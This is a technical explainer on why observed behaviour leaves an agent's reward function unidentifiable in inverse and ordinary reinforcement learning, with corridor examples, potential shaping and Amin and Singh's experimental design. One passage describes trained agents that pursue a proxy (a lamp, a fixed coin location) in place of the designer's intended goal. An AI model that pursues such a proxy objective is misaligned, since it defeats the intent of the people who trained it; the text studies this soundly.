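# Unidentifiable reward functions: why behaviour does not settle an agent's objective, in inverse and in ordinary reinforcement learning

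## Background: reward functions, behaviour and the two directions of inference

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that plays a game or steers a robot, learns by trial and error to get as much reward as it can. A reward function is the rule that gives a number to each situation the agent can reach. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works in the opposite direction, with an observer who watches how an agent behaves and tries to infer which reward function it is acting on. Usually many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. The reward function is unidentifiable if several would still fit however much data of that kind the observer collected.

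The difficulty also arises outside machine learning, such as when an economist infers what workers want from the jobs they accept, or a psychologist infers what a mouse wants from its path through a maze.

### A corridor with three states

An agent stands on one of three squares in a corridor: left, middle or right. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays. A move into an end wall leaves it where it was. The squares are the states and the three options are the actions. Transition probabilities give the chance of ending up in each state after each action. Here the outcome of every action is certain, so these probabilities are all 0 or 1. On a slippery floor, a move to the right might work only nine times in ten.

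The reward function assigns a number to each square, and the agent receives that number whenever a step ends there, even if it stayed put. The notation (0, 0, 1) means a reward of 0 on the left and middle squares and 1 on the right.

Rewards arrive step after step, so the agent needs a way to add them up. The usual method shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

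r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

The discount factor alone can change behaviour. Suppose the reward function is (0.5, 0, 1) and the agent starts on the left. Staying there forever yields 0.5/(1 − γ). Walking to the right-hand square and staying there includes one step with no reward and yields γ/(1 − γ). Walking yields more at γ = 0.9 (9 against 5), but staying yields more at γ = 0.3 (roughly 0.71 against 0.43).

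*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) uses "environment" to mean the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but not the reward function. An environment plus a reward function is a Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions over time in machine learning and economics.

A policy is a rule that determines which action, or mix of actions, the agent takes in each state. The corridor has three states with three actions each, so it has 27 policies that pick a single action in each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any starting state.

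### From reward to behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which this literature calls forward reinforcement learning when it needs the contrast, starts from a known reward function and looks for a good policy. In a world as small as the corridor nobody needs trial and error, because the answer follows from an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Let V(s) be the best return available from state s. Then

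V(s) = the largest value, over all actions, of the average of R(s′) + γV(s′),

where s′ is the next state, R(s′) is its reward, and the average runs over the places where the action might lead. The best return from here is the next reward plus the discounted best return from there. For the reward function (0, 0, 1) and γ = 0.9, the solution is V = 9 on the left square and 10 on the other two.

The same calculation gives a value for each action in each state, which is the return from taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards.

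| State | Move left | Stay | Move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8.1 | 8.1 | 9 |
| Middle | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Right | 9 | 10 | 10 |

An optimal policy picks the action with the largest number in each row. The agent therefore moves right until it reaches the right-hand square, where it either stays or pushes against the wall. Those two actions have the same effect, so two of the 27 policies are optimal.

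Real problems have far too many states to solve this way, and often nobody knows the transition probabilities. Q-learning, one of the oldest methods for such cases, fills in the table from experience. The table starts with nine zeros. When the agent takes a step, it moves the entry for that state and action part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the largest entry for the state it has reached. If it moves the entry halfway each time, a first step from middle to right, which brings a reward of 1, raises the entry from 0 to 0.5. A later step from left to middle brings no reward, but the largest entry for the middle square is now 0.5, so the target is 0.45 and the entry for moving right from the left square becomes 0.225. In this way, the reward gradually affects entries for squares further back along the corridor. As Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in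 their survey of the two fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the estimates converge on the true values provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate.

All of this assumes a reward function. For chess, the designer can write one in a line: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is much less clear what to write for clearing a table or scrambling an egg, two examples that Rawat and Rust take from earlier work.

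### From behaviour to reward

IRL is meant for cases of that second kind. The observer knows the environment and sees what the agent does, either as a complete policy or, more realistically, as trajectories (records of the states it visited and the actions it took). The observer must also assume something about how the agent's reward function produces its actions. In the simplest version, the agent is assumed to act optimally, and the task is to find a reward function under which the observed policy is optimal.

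Sometimes it is enough to copy an expert's behaviour, which is the subject of imitation learning, instead of inferring the reward function behind it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives a method that uses IRL to produce a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's own unknown reward function, even though the method may never recover that function. Someone who only wants to match the expert's performance on the demonstrated task can therefore tolerate a lot of ambiguity about the reward function.

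A copied policy is less useful once the environment changes. Suppose somebody rewires the corridor so that the actions "left" and "right" swap effects. The copied policy now drives the agent into the left-hand wall and keeps it there, earning nothing. An observer who had learned that the agent was trying to reach the right-hand square could quickly work out the new optimal policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues more generally that even a slight change in transition noise is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while a reward function still applies.

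Economists want to know people's preferences for the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data could hardly show what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed how they would act under other tax rates. It found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A summary of behaviour under the old tax could not have supported that prediction. Similarly, in the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how Google Maps users trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and then used the result to recommend routes.

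Sometimes researchers want to know the reward for its own sake. Amin and Singh give the example of an experimental psychologist who wants to know what motivates a mouse, and more generally of anyone who wants an interpretable model of an agent. Steinhardt and Evans note a more ambitious proposal in an essay for the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The proposal, associated mainly with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is to use IRL to learn human values so that AI systems can act on them. They think the approach is promising, but spend most of the essay on ways it could go wrong.

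### What it means to identify a reward function

In each of these uses, it matters whether the observer has found the right reward function or only one that fits the observed behaviour. Two different problems can prevent the observer from finding the right one.

One reason an estimate can be poor is a shortage of data. If the corridor floor is slippery and the observer has seen only three attempts to move right, any estimate of the chance of slipping will be poor, but three thousand attempts would make it good. The chance of slipping is identifiable, so the observer only needs more data.

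The other obstacle remains however much data the observer collects. Someone told only that two numbers add up to ten cannot work out what they are, however often the fact is repeated. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) gives the standard definition of identification for models of choice. Two sets of preferences are observationally equivalent if they predict the same probability for every choice in every situation the data cover. A model is identified if no two different sets of preferences are observationally equivalent. The definition assumes that the observer knows the choice probabilities exactly, so sample size does not matter. In the corridor, this means that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, and the question is whether only one reward function could explain it.

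A reward function of zero everywhere shows that behaviour does not determine the reward function. Under (0, 0, 0), every policy earns a return of 0, so all 27 are optimal, as is every mixture of them. This reward function therefore fits an agent that always moves right, one that moves back and forth, and one that never moves. The same is true of any constant reward function, because a reward of c on every square gives a return of 10c at γ = 0.9, whatever the agent does.

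The all-zero reward would still fit the agent's behaviour if the corridor were lengthened or rewired, so observing the agent in other environments does not rule it out. Amin and Singh point out that an agent whose true reward is zero everywhere may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent rewarded for being in the right-hand square. An IRL algorithm guaranteed to identify the first agent's reward would therefore get the second agent's wrong. To avoid this problem, they make one exception and accept any answer as correct when the agent's real reward function is constant.

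Hardly anyone believes that a mouse in a maze is indifferent to everything, as the all-zero reward implies. This reward is also the least useful explanation of the mouse's behaviour, because it allows every policy in the rewired corridor and so predicts nothing. It still matters, because it shows that we can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and learn nothing about the agent. An IRL method therefore needs some further ground for preferring one reward function to another.

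### Where the problem came from

In computer science the subject goes back to a three-page abstract, Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, which suggested IRL as a way to build computational models of human and animal behaviour. Two years later Ng and Russell (2000) formalised the problem and gave algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and later papers often date the field from there. They described the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal and called the size of that set "degeneracy". To choose from the set, they proposed taking the reward function that most clearly distinguishes the observed policy from suboptimal ones. This excludes the all-zero reward, under which no policy is suboptimal. The rule is only a heuristic, because the reward functions it rejects fit the behaviour just as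 well. According to Amin and Singh, much of the work that followed developed other rules of this type. Amin and Singh then divided the ambiguity into a part that nothing can remove and a part that can be removed by observing the agent in more environments.

Economists had met the problem earlier, in a field they call dynamic discrete choice. They infer people's utilities, the counterpart of rewards, from a series of choices such as when to retire or which job to take. By 1994 the economist John Rust had stated that such models are, in general, not identified.

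In these models, each action carries a small random bonus or penalty that the person choosing knows but the observer cannot see, so two people in the same observed situation can act differently. Under the usual assumption about these bonuses and penalties, better actions are more likely but no action is ruled out. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, with suitable scaling, a widely used form of IRL yields exactly the same choice probabilities. That form of IRL instead attributes the randomness to a bonus that the agent earns for keeping its choices varied.

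This kind of randomness rules out the all-zero reward. An agent with zero reward everywhere in the corridor would take its three actions equally often, and an observer could see that the observed agent does not. The wider ambiguity remains, and Magnac and Thesmar determined its extent. If the observer fixes the distribution of the shocks, the discount factor, and the present and future utilities of one reference action, exactly one set of utilities for the other actions matches the data. But the data cannot determine what to fix these at, because whatever values the observer picks, some utilities for the other actions will reproduce the observed choices perfectly.

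The discount factor is the most striking item on that list, as the corridor shows even without shocks. An agent that moves right from every square and stays at the end may be far-sighted, with γ = 0.9, and care only about the right-hand square, with rewards (0, 0, 1). Or it may ignore the future, with γ = 0, and like each square better than the one before, with rewards (0, 1, 2). The second agent compares 0 with 1 on the left square and 0, 1 and 2 on the middle square, and moves right both times, so its policy is the same as the first agent's. Amin and Singh avoid this problem by treating the discount factor as a known part of the environment, which an economist studying real people usually cannot do.

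Magnac and Thesmar show that if the shock distribution and the discount factor are known, the data still determine the difference in value between certain plans. For example, one plan might be to move now and stay next time, and the other to stay both times, with optimal choices afterwards in each case. The data do not determine how those differences break down into a utility for each action in each state unless the observer supplies the utilities of the reference action.

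### When the designer supplies the reward

In all these cases the agent has a reward function that the observer does not know. Forward reinforcement learning seems to avoid this problem, because the designer wrote the reward function and can read it.

But training produces a policy. The Q-learning table for the corridor held nine estimates of future return, not the reward function itself. Suppose a lamp hangs above the right-hand square throughout training, where the agent can see it. A policy of going to the right-hand end and a policy of going to the lamp then lead to the same steps and earn the same rewards. If somebody later moves the lamp to the left, the designer's reward function still favours the right-hand square, but training never gave the agent a reason to prefer that square to the lamp. Researchers have observed a similar case in a game-playing agent trained to collect a coin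 that always lay in the same place. These cases raise the question of whether training can leave open what an agent pursues even when the designer supplies the reward.

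## Reward functions that no behaviour could tell apart

An agent that pursues the lamp and an agent that pursues the right-hand square behave differently once somebody moves the lamp. For other pairs of different reward functions, no change to the corridor would make the agents behave differently. Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. They call the ambiguity between such functions representational unidentifiability, because they regard the functions as different ways of writing down the same incentives. They also include the all-zero reward in this category.

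### Units and background reward

Let R be a reward function on states, α a positive number and c any number. At each step, an agent with the reward function αR + c receives α times what it would have received under R, plus c. Since c + γc + γ²c + … adds up to c/(1 − γ),

return under αR + c = α × (return under R) + c/(1 − γ).

The last term is the same for every policy, and multiplying by a positive number does not change the order of the returns. The two reward functions therefore rank all policies in the same order. The argument does not depend on the transition probabilities or the value of γ, so it holds in every environment.

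In the corridor, doubling the rewards (0, 0, 1) and adding 3 gives (3, 3, 5). At γ = 0.9, this raises the return for walking from the left-hand square to the right-hand one and staying there from 9 to 2 × 9 + 30 = 48. The return for staying on the left rises from 0 to 30. Amin and Singh compare the multiplication to counting in cents instead of dollars, and describe the constant as background reward that the agent receives whatever it does.

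Adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves the best behaviour unchanged only if the agent collects it forever. In a game that can end, adding 1 per step gives the agent a reason to prolong the game, and subtracting 1 per step gives it a reason to finish quickly.

Amin and Singh pick one representative from each class by subtracting the lowest reward from every state's reward and dividing by the gap between the highest and the lowest. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1, 2, 3) after the subtraction and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) after the division. A constant reward function becomes zero everywhere. They call this representative the canonical form, and prove that two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent exactly when their canonical forms match.

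Half of the proof is the argument above, because a reward function and its canonical form differ only by a scaling and a shift. The other half takes two different canonical forms, R and R′, and builds an environment in which their optimal policies differ.

Suppose that R and R′ disagree about which states are worst. Then some state s has, say, reward 0 under R and more than 0 under R′. Let t be a state with reward 0 under R′, and consider an environment with one action that always leads to s and another that always leads to t. The agent with R′ strictly prefers s. No state is worse than s under R, so the agent with R either prefers t or is indifferent. A similar environment works if R and R′ disagree about which states are best.

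If the two reward functions agree on the worst and best states, they must disagree about some state in between. Suppose its reward is 1/3 under R and 1/2 under R′. This time one action leads to that state for certain, and the other gives a 40% chance of the best state and a 60% chance of the worst. Both actions remain available in every state, so the agent only has to compare the next rewards. The gamble is worth 0.4 on average, so the agent with R takes it and the agent with R′ chooses the certain state. There is always a probability between two different rewards, so the same construction works for any such disagreement.

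Gambles of this kind come from utility theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a rational person's choices between lotteries determine their utilities up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, the same two operations as here.

The canonical form therefore removes very little. With three squares in the corridor, it leaves open which square is best, which is worst and where the remaining one lies between them. The reward functions (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1) are not equivalent, even though at γ = 0.9 both send the agent right from every square of the ordinary corridor. A different environment can remove this ambiguity, which is called experimental unidentifiability.

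### Rewards for steps instead of states

So far the reward for a step has depended only on where the step ends. Many papers use a more general reward R(s, a, s′), which may also depend on the state s where the step starts and on the action a. With this form, the agent can be penalised for leaving a room as well as rewarded for entering one. The more general form also allows more reward functions that fit the same behaviour.

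Ng, Harada and Russell described the best-known family of these in 1999. Take any function Φ that gives a number, the potential, to each state, and add to the reward for each step

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) recounts an earlier proof that potential shaping, a way of changing the reward function, leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any transition probabilities.

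An example with two states, A and B, shows why. At each step the agent either stays where it is or moves to the other state. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 5.

| Step | Shaping term |
|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Cross from A to B | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Cross from B to A | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Stay at B | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |

An agent that crosses from A to B and back receives 4.5 and then −5. The −5 comes one step later, so the discount factor of 0.9 reduces it to −4.5 and the round trip is worth 0. Staying at B is also worth 0 overall, because the agent loses 0.5 on every later step and those losses have a discounted sum of 4.5. If the designer gave the 4.5 reward but no penalty for leaving B or staying there, an agent could go back and forth forever and collect a discounted total of about 23.7.

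The same cancellation happens along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted shaping terms are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Each positive term cancels with the negative term from the next step, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. As n grows, γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches zero. Shaping therefore lowers the return from s₀ by exactly Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so it cannot change how policies rank. A constant shift is the special case in which the potential is the same number k in every state, which makes the shaping term −(1 − γ)k on every step.

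Amin and Singh's class excludes potential shaping because their rewards depend only on the arrival state, while a shaping term also depends on the state the agent leaves. A shaping term would fit their framework only if Φ were the same for every state, and it would then reduce to the constant shift.

Their definition also demands agreement at every discount factor, and shaping works for only one. Suppose somebody builds a shaping term for γ and then applies it to an agent with a different discount factor δ. The term splits into two parts:

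γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [δΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − δ)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is a correct shaping term for δ and cancels as before. The remaining term, (γ − δ)Φ(s′), acts as a real reward for every arrival at s′.

In the two-state loop this can reverse the agent's behaviour. The original reward is 0.3 for each step that ends at A and 0 for each step that ends at B. With the shaping terms added, the reward is 0.3 for staying at A, 4.5 for crossing to B, −4.7 for crossing back and −0.5 for staying at B. At γ = 0.9, the agent goes to A and stays there under both rewards. At γ = 0.8, the leftover reward is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for each step that ends at B, which is more than the 0.3 for A. The agent still goes to A under the original reward, but under the shaped reward it now goes to B and stays there.

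### What different kinds of data leave open

Observers can also learn about a reward function from sources other than an optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies, for a range of these sources, which changes to the reward function no amount of data could reveal. Its results assume a single known environment with finitely many states and actions, unlimited data, and rewards that may depend on the state, the action and the next state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends some identifiability results to continuous states and actions.

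Besides scaling and shaping, the catalogue needs two more kinds of change. One is redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's different outcomes but keeps their average the same. Suppose a move right from the middle of the slippery corridor works nine times in ten, and otherwise the agent stays put. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for slipping averages 0.9, and so does a reward of 0 for success and 9 for slipping, so the agent has no reason to act differently. Redistribution can also assign any reward to steps that never happen.

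The broadest kind of change to a reward function preserves only which actions are optimal in each state. In the ordinary corridor at γ = 0.9, the reward functions (0.5, 0, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1) have the same optimal policies. Staying on the left is better than staying in the middle under the first function and worse under the second, but an optimal agent does neither.

In the table, a fragment is a finite stretch of behaviour, and a whole trajectory begins in one of the environment's starting states and continues forever. In a comparison, a person picks the better of two examples of behaviour.

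| Data | What Skalse and colleagues prove it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, including positive scaling, shaping and redistribution |
| Noisily rational policy, noise level known | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with an equal potential at all starting states, and the rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
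| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least positive scaling and the rewards for impossible steps; more in some environments |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least positive scaling and everything that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave open; the full extent is an open question |

Comparing fragments can reveal shaping because shaping changes a fragment's return by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which depends on where the fragment ends. For whole trajectories, the change is −Φ(s₀). If all starting states have the same potential, every return changes by the same amount, so the comparisons stay the same.

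It may seem odd that noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. The reason is the kind of noise that Skalse and colleagues assume, in which people make more mistakes when two returns are close. If the returns are G₁ and G₂, the probability of choosing the second example is

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

where a larger β means a more reliable judge. With β = 1, the judge picks the better example about 73% of the time when the returns differ by 1, and about 88% of the time when they differ by 2. The error rate therefore measures the size of the difference, while a perfect judge reveals only its direction. This advantage depends on the noise having exactly this form, and on enough repetitions of each comparison to measure the error rate. Real judges are unlikely to oblige on either count.

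Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the reward function. An observer who only wants an optimal policy for the same environment can get one from almost every source in the catalogue. Noiseless comparisons of fragments are an exception, because they give only the order of the fragments, and when outcomes are uncertain the optimal policy can also depend on how much better one outcome is than another.

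A stricter requirement is that the learnt reward function rank all policies correctly. Skalse and colleagues note that this may matter in practice because reinforcement learning often doesn't find the best policy. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions give the same ranking exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, shaping and redistribution. Data from a noisily rational agent is enough to determine this ranking, but data from an optimal agent generally isn't, as the two reward functions that disagree about the left and middle squares illustrate.

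### Whether the ambiguity matters

Amin and Singh argue that representational unidentifiability is in some ways superficial and that observers should ignore it. This is nearly true by definition for their own class of reward functions, which have the same optimal policies in every environment. Someone who wants to predict or reproduce optimal behaviour can use any of these functions equally well.

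The units do matter when someone adds the reward function to another one. Suppose an engineer learns that an agent's reward is (0, 0, 1), then adds a penalty of 2 for entering the right-hand square because the floor there is fragile. The sum is (0, 0, −1), and the new agent avoids that square. If the engineer had used the equivalent reward function (0, 0, 100), the sum would have been (0, 0, 98) and the penalty would not have changed the agent's behaviour. The units also affect how a noisily rational agent behaves, because it makes fewer mistakes when the differences in reward are larger.

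The problem is more serious when rewards can depend on the state, action and next state, and the environment changes. Skalse and Abate consider an observer who has seen unlimited behaviour in one environment, from an agent that is optimal or noisily rational in one of two standard ways. If the transition probabilities then change, even in a single state, some reward functions that fitted the old behaviour perfectly will have different optimal policies from the true one. The observer cannot tell from the old behaviour whether they have chosen one of these.

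In the slippery corridor, let x be the reward for a successful move right from the middle and y the reward for a slip. On the old floor, only the average 0.9x + 0.1y affects behaviour. It equals 0.9 for the original rewards of 1 and 0, and also for x = 2.8 and y = −16.2. If the floor gets worse and the move works only eight times in ten, the original rewards average 0.8, while the alternative ones average −1. Other choices of x and y can produce any other average on the new floor and still match the old one. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that wherever an action's transition probabilities have changed, its expected reward in the new environment can take any value.

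Skalse and Abate prove a matching result for the discount factor, which holds unless actions don't affect where the agent goes. The potential Φ can be arbitrarily large, so the leftover reward (γ − δ)Φ(s′) can outweigh the real reward even when δ is very close to γ.

They also measure the disagreement, using a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 when the rankings are exactly opposite. Whatever behaviour the observer saw, and however slight the change, the reward functions that fit that behaviour include pairs whose distance after the change is arbitrarily close to 1.

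Both results describe the worst case, and small changes need extreme rewards to have effects this large. If the chance of success in the corridor falls only from 0.9 to 0.89, an average of −1 on the new floor requires x = 19.9 and y = −170.1. An observer who assumes that rewards are smaller can exclude such candidates. Skalse and colleagues also note that their result about transition probabilities requires the reward to depend on where a step ends. If it depends only on the current state and action, it cannot be redistributed among the possible next states.

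The different kinds of change fare differently when the environment does not stay the same:

| Change to the reward function | Optimal policies still agree if the transition probabilities change? | Optimal policies still agree if the discount factor changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Yes | Yes |
| Constant shift | Yes | Yes |
| Potential shaping | Yes | Not in general |
| Redistribution | Not in general | Yes |
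| Other changes that keep the same actions optimal | Not in general | Not in general |

Only scaling and constant shifts are safe in both columns. These are the two operations in Amin and Singh's class, so the proofs about transfer do not contradict their work. By Amin and Singh's definition, redistribution is experimental ambiguity, because watching the agent on a floor with a different grip would reveal it. Skalse and colleagues suggest using data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity.

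When rewards are assigned to steps and the discount factor stays fixed, changing the environment cannot reveal potential shaping in an optimal agent's behaviour, just as it cannot reveal the units of reward. A psychologist can rebuild a maze much more easily than change how heavily a mouse discounts the future. Unlike a change of units, though, shaping can affect what an optimal agent does when the discount factor changes. An engineer who learns a reward function from a person with a discount factor of 0.9, and then trains a robot on it with 0.99, may get a robot that pursues a different goal from the person's.

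Shaping can also mislead someone who only wants to understand the agent, which was one of Amin and Singh's reasons for wanting the reward function. At γ = 0.9, an optimal agent in the two-state loop never crosses from A to B, yet the shaped version gives that crossing a reward of 4.5, by far the largest. A reader who saw those rewards would naturally conclude that the agent is keen to get to B.

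## Reward functions that a single environment cannot tell apart

Experimental unidentifiability is the ambiguity between reward functions that fit the behaviour seen so far but have different canonical forms, such as (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1) in the ordinary corridor. When the agent acts optimally, the observer can calculate exactly how much of this ambiguity remains after watching it in one environment.

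### The region of reward functions that fit

The calculation uses a condition from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A policy is optimal exactly when the agent cannot raise its return, in any state, by departing from the policy for one step and then going back to it.

Take the corridor with γ = 0.9 and an agent that always goes to the right-hand square and stays. Call the rewards of the three squares R₁, R₂ and R₃, from left to right. Let G be the return from arriving at a square and then following the policy, including the reward for the arrival itself:

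G₃ = R₃ + 0.9R₃ + 0.81R₃ + … = 10R₃

G₂ = R₂ + 0.9G₃ = R₂ + 9R₃

G₁ = R₁ + 0.9G₂ = R₁ + 0.9R₂ + 8.1R₃

In the middle square, the agent moves right when it could have stayed. That is optimal only if G₃ ≥ G₂, which simplifies to

R₂ ≤ R₃.

In the left-hand square, it moves to the middle when it could have stayed, which requires G₂ ≥ G₁, or

R₁ ≤ 0.9R₃ + 0.1R₂.

The other possible departures add no new conditions. The second inequality compares the reward for waiting one more step on the left with the loss from postponing the walk, which is a tenth of G₂.

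The reward functions (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.9, 1) and (0.8, 0, 1) all satisfy both inequalities. An agent with (0.95, 0, 1) would stay on the left, where it earns 9.5 in total instead of 9, so the observer can rule that function out.

For a larger environment, let P_a be the table of transition probabilities under action a, P_π the table under the observed policy, R the list of rewards and I the identity matrix. The return G is then (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, and the policy is optimal exactly when

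(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

for every action a and in every state. Each line of this condition compares weighted sums of the rewards. If two reward functions pass, every weighted average of them passes too, so the functions that fit form a convex region, with flat sides and no gaps or dents. Halfway between (0, 0.9, 1) and (0.8, 0, 1), for example, lies (0.4, 0.45, 1), which also fits. The all-zero reward turns every line into 0 ≥ 0, so it belongs to every such region.

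In canonical form, every reward function in the corridor's region except the all-zero one has reward 1 on the right-hand square. Either the left-hand square has reward 0 and the middle square has any reward from 0 to 1, or the middle square has reward 0 and the left-hand square has any reward from 0 to 0.9. The observer has seen everything the agent does in this corridor and has learned which square the agent likes best, but hardly anything about the other two.

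Now suppose somebody walls off the right-hand square and puts the agent in one of the other two. With rewards (0, 0.9, 1) it goes to the middle and stays, while with (0.8, 0, 1) it goes to the left. If the agent goes to the middle, the observer learns that R₁ ≤ R₂ and can rule out (0.8, 0, 1). The observer can't rule out (0, 0, 1), because an agent with those rewards has no preference between the two open squares and might also go to the middle. To distinguish (0, 0, 1) from (0, 0.9, 1), the observer could let the agent choose between staying in the middle square and taking a coin flip that sends it permanently to one end or the other. An agent with rewards (0, 0.9, 1) would stay, while one with (0, 0, 1) would take the coin flip.

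Each environment produces its own region of reward functions, and only those in every region fit everything the observer has seen. Amin and Singh illustrate this with a maze in which the agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that lies on some of those paths. A second maze shows that y does attract the agent. A third shows that it prefers y if y is at most four steps away and x at least eleven. Suppose γ = 0.9, the two squares hold the only rewards, and the agent stays wherever it ends up. Preferring y at four steps to x at eleven then means that the reward at y is at least 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of the reward at x. The experimenter can narrow the range further by moving walls to vary the distances.

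### An observer who can build any environment

Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose any transition probabilities can find an optimal agent's canonical reward function to any precision, unless the agent's rewards are all equal. Their method needs only two actions. It finds the best and worst states, then measures the others against them.

To find the best state, the observer pairs up the states. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other sends it to the partner state. The state the agent chooses is at least as good as the other. With 100 states, a single environment contains 50 of these tests. The observer pairs the 50 preferred states again in a second environment, which leaves 25, and five more environments leave 13, 7, 4, 2 and then 1, for a total of seven. Finding the worst state takes another seven environments, in which the observer keeps the less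 preferred state from each pair.

The observer then builds an environment in which the agent can never leave the best or worst state. In every other state it can stay or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p. In canonical form the best state has reward 1 and the worst 0, so the gamble is worth p per step on average. The current state's reward is therefore at least p if the agent stays and at most p if it gambles.

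The observer sets p to the midpoint of the remaining range in each test, which halves the range. For a state whose true reward is 0.9, the search runs as follows.

| Chance of the best state | Agent's choice | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stay | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | Stay | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.875 | Stay | 0.875 to 1 |
| 0.9375 | Gamble | 0.875 to 0.9375 |
| 0.9063 | Gamble | 0.875 to 0.9063 |
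| 0.8906 | Stay | 0.8906 to 0.9063 |

After six tests the range is 1/64 wide, so its midpoint is less than 0.01 from the true value. Each state has its own gamble with its own p, so six environments are enough for all 98 remaining states. The total for 100 states and a precision of 0.01 is 7 + 7 + 6 = 20 environments.

In general, for d states and a precision of ε, the number of environments needed grows at most in proportion to log(d/ε), written O(log(d/ε)). Doubling the number of states adds one environment to each of the two searches for an extreme state, and halving ε adds one to the search with gambles. For a million states at the same precision, 46 environments would be enough.

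The number of environments is this small because each one tests the agent in every state at once. The 20 environments contain nearly 800 choices, and the proof assumes that the observer sees the agent's complete policy, which includes all of them. An observer who only watches the agent move around would see far less. In the environments with gambles, an agent either stays where it started or ends up stuck in the best or worst state, so each run reveals its choice in only one state, and this observer would need hundreds of runs.

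Amin and Singh treat the discount factor γ as known, but the tests do not depend on its value, because the agent compares two options that each give a constant average reward forever. In a maze with fixed distances, by contrast, the observer must know γ to convert a preference for the nearer square into a ratio of rewards.

### When only some environments are available

Amin and Singh think it unrealistic for an observer to control an agent's surroundings so completely. Someone who studies mice can move the walls of a maze but cannot build a passage that leads to the food 89% of the time and to the far corner otherwise. Their second algorithm therefore chooses from a fixed collection of environments. Trying them all would reveal as much as the collection can, so the aim is to learn as much as possible from a few.

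The algorithm measures progress by the volume of the region of reward functions that still fit the observed behaviour. An observer who considers some reward functions more likely than others can weight the volume accordingly. For each available environment, the algorithm computes the least volume that the agent's behaviour there could remove. It picks the environment where this minimum is largest, observes the agent there, cuts down the region and repeats. The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it takes the best next step without planning further ahead.

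An observation can only rule out reward functions that remain possible, so it never removes more volume late in the process than it would have removed earlier. Amin and Singh use this property, known as submodularity, to compare the greedy algorithm with the best possible strategy. Let OPT be the largest volume that any strategy is guaranteed to remove with n environments. While the greedy algorithm falls short of OPT, each of its choices closes at least 1/n of the remaining gap, so after n ln(OPT/ε) environments it has removed at least OPT − ε.

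Suppose the starting volume is 1 and the best strategy uses five environments. The greedy algorithm then needs at most about 5 × ln(100), or 23, environments to come within 0.01 of what that strategy guarantees. Here ε = 0.01 measures volume, not error in the rewards. A region can have a tiny volume and still stretch a long way in one direction, leaving the observer very unsure about one combination of rewards. The guarantee also compares the algorithm only with the best strategy for the available collection of environments. If no maze in that collection can separate two reward functions, that strategy cannot separate them either.

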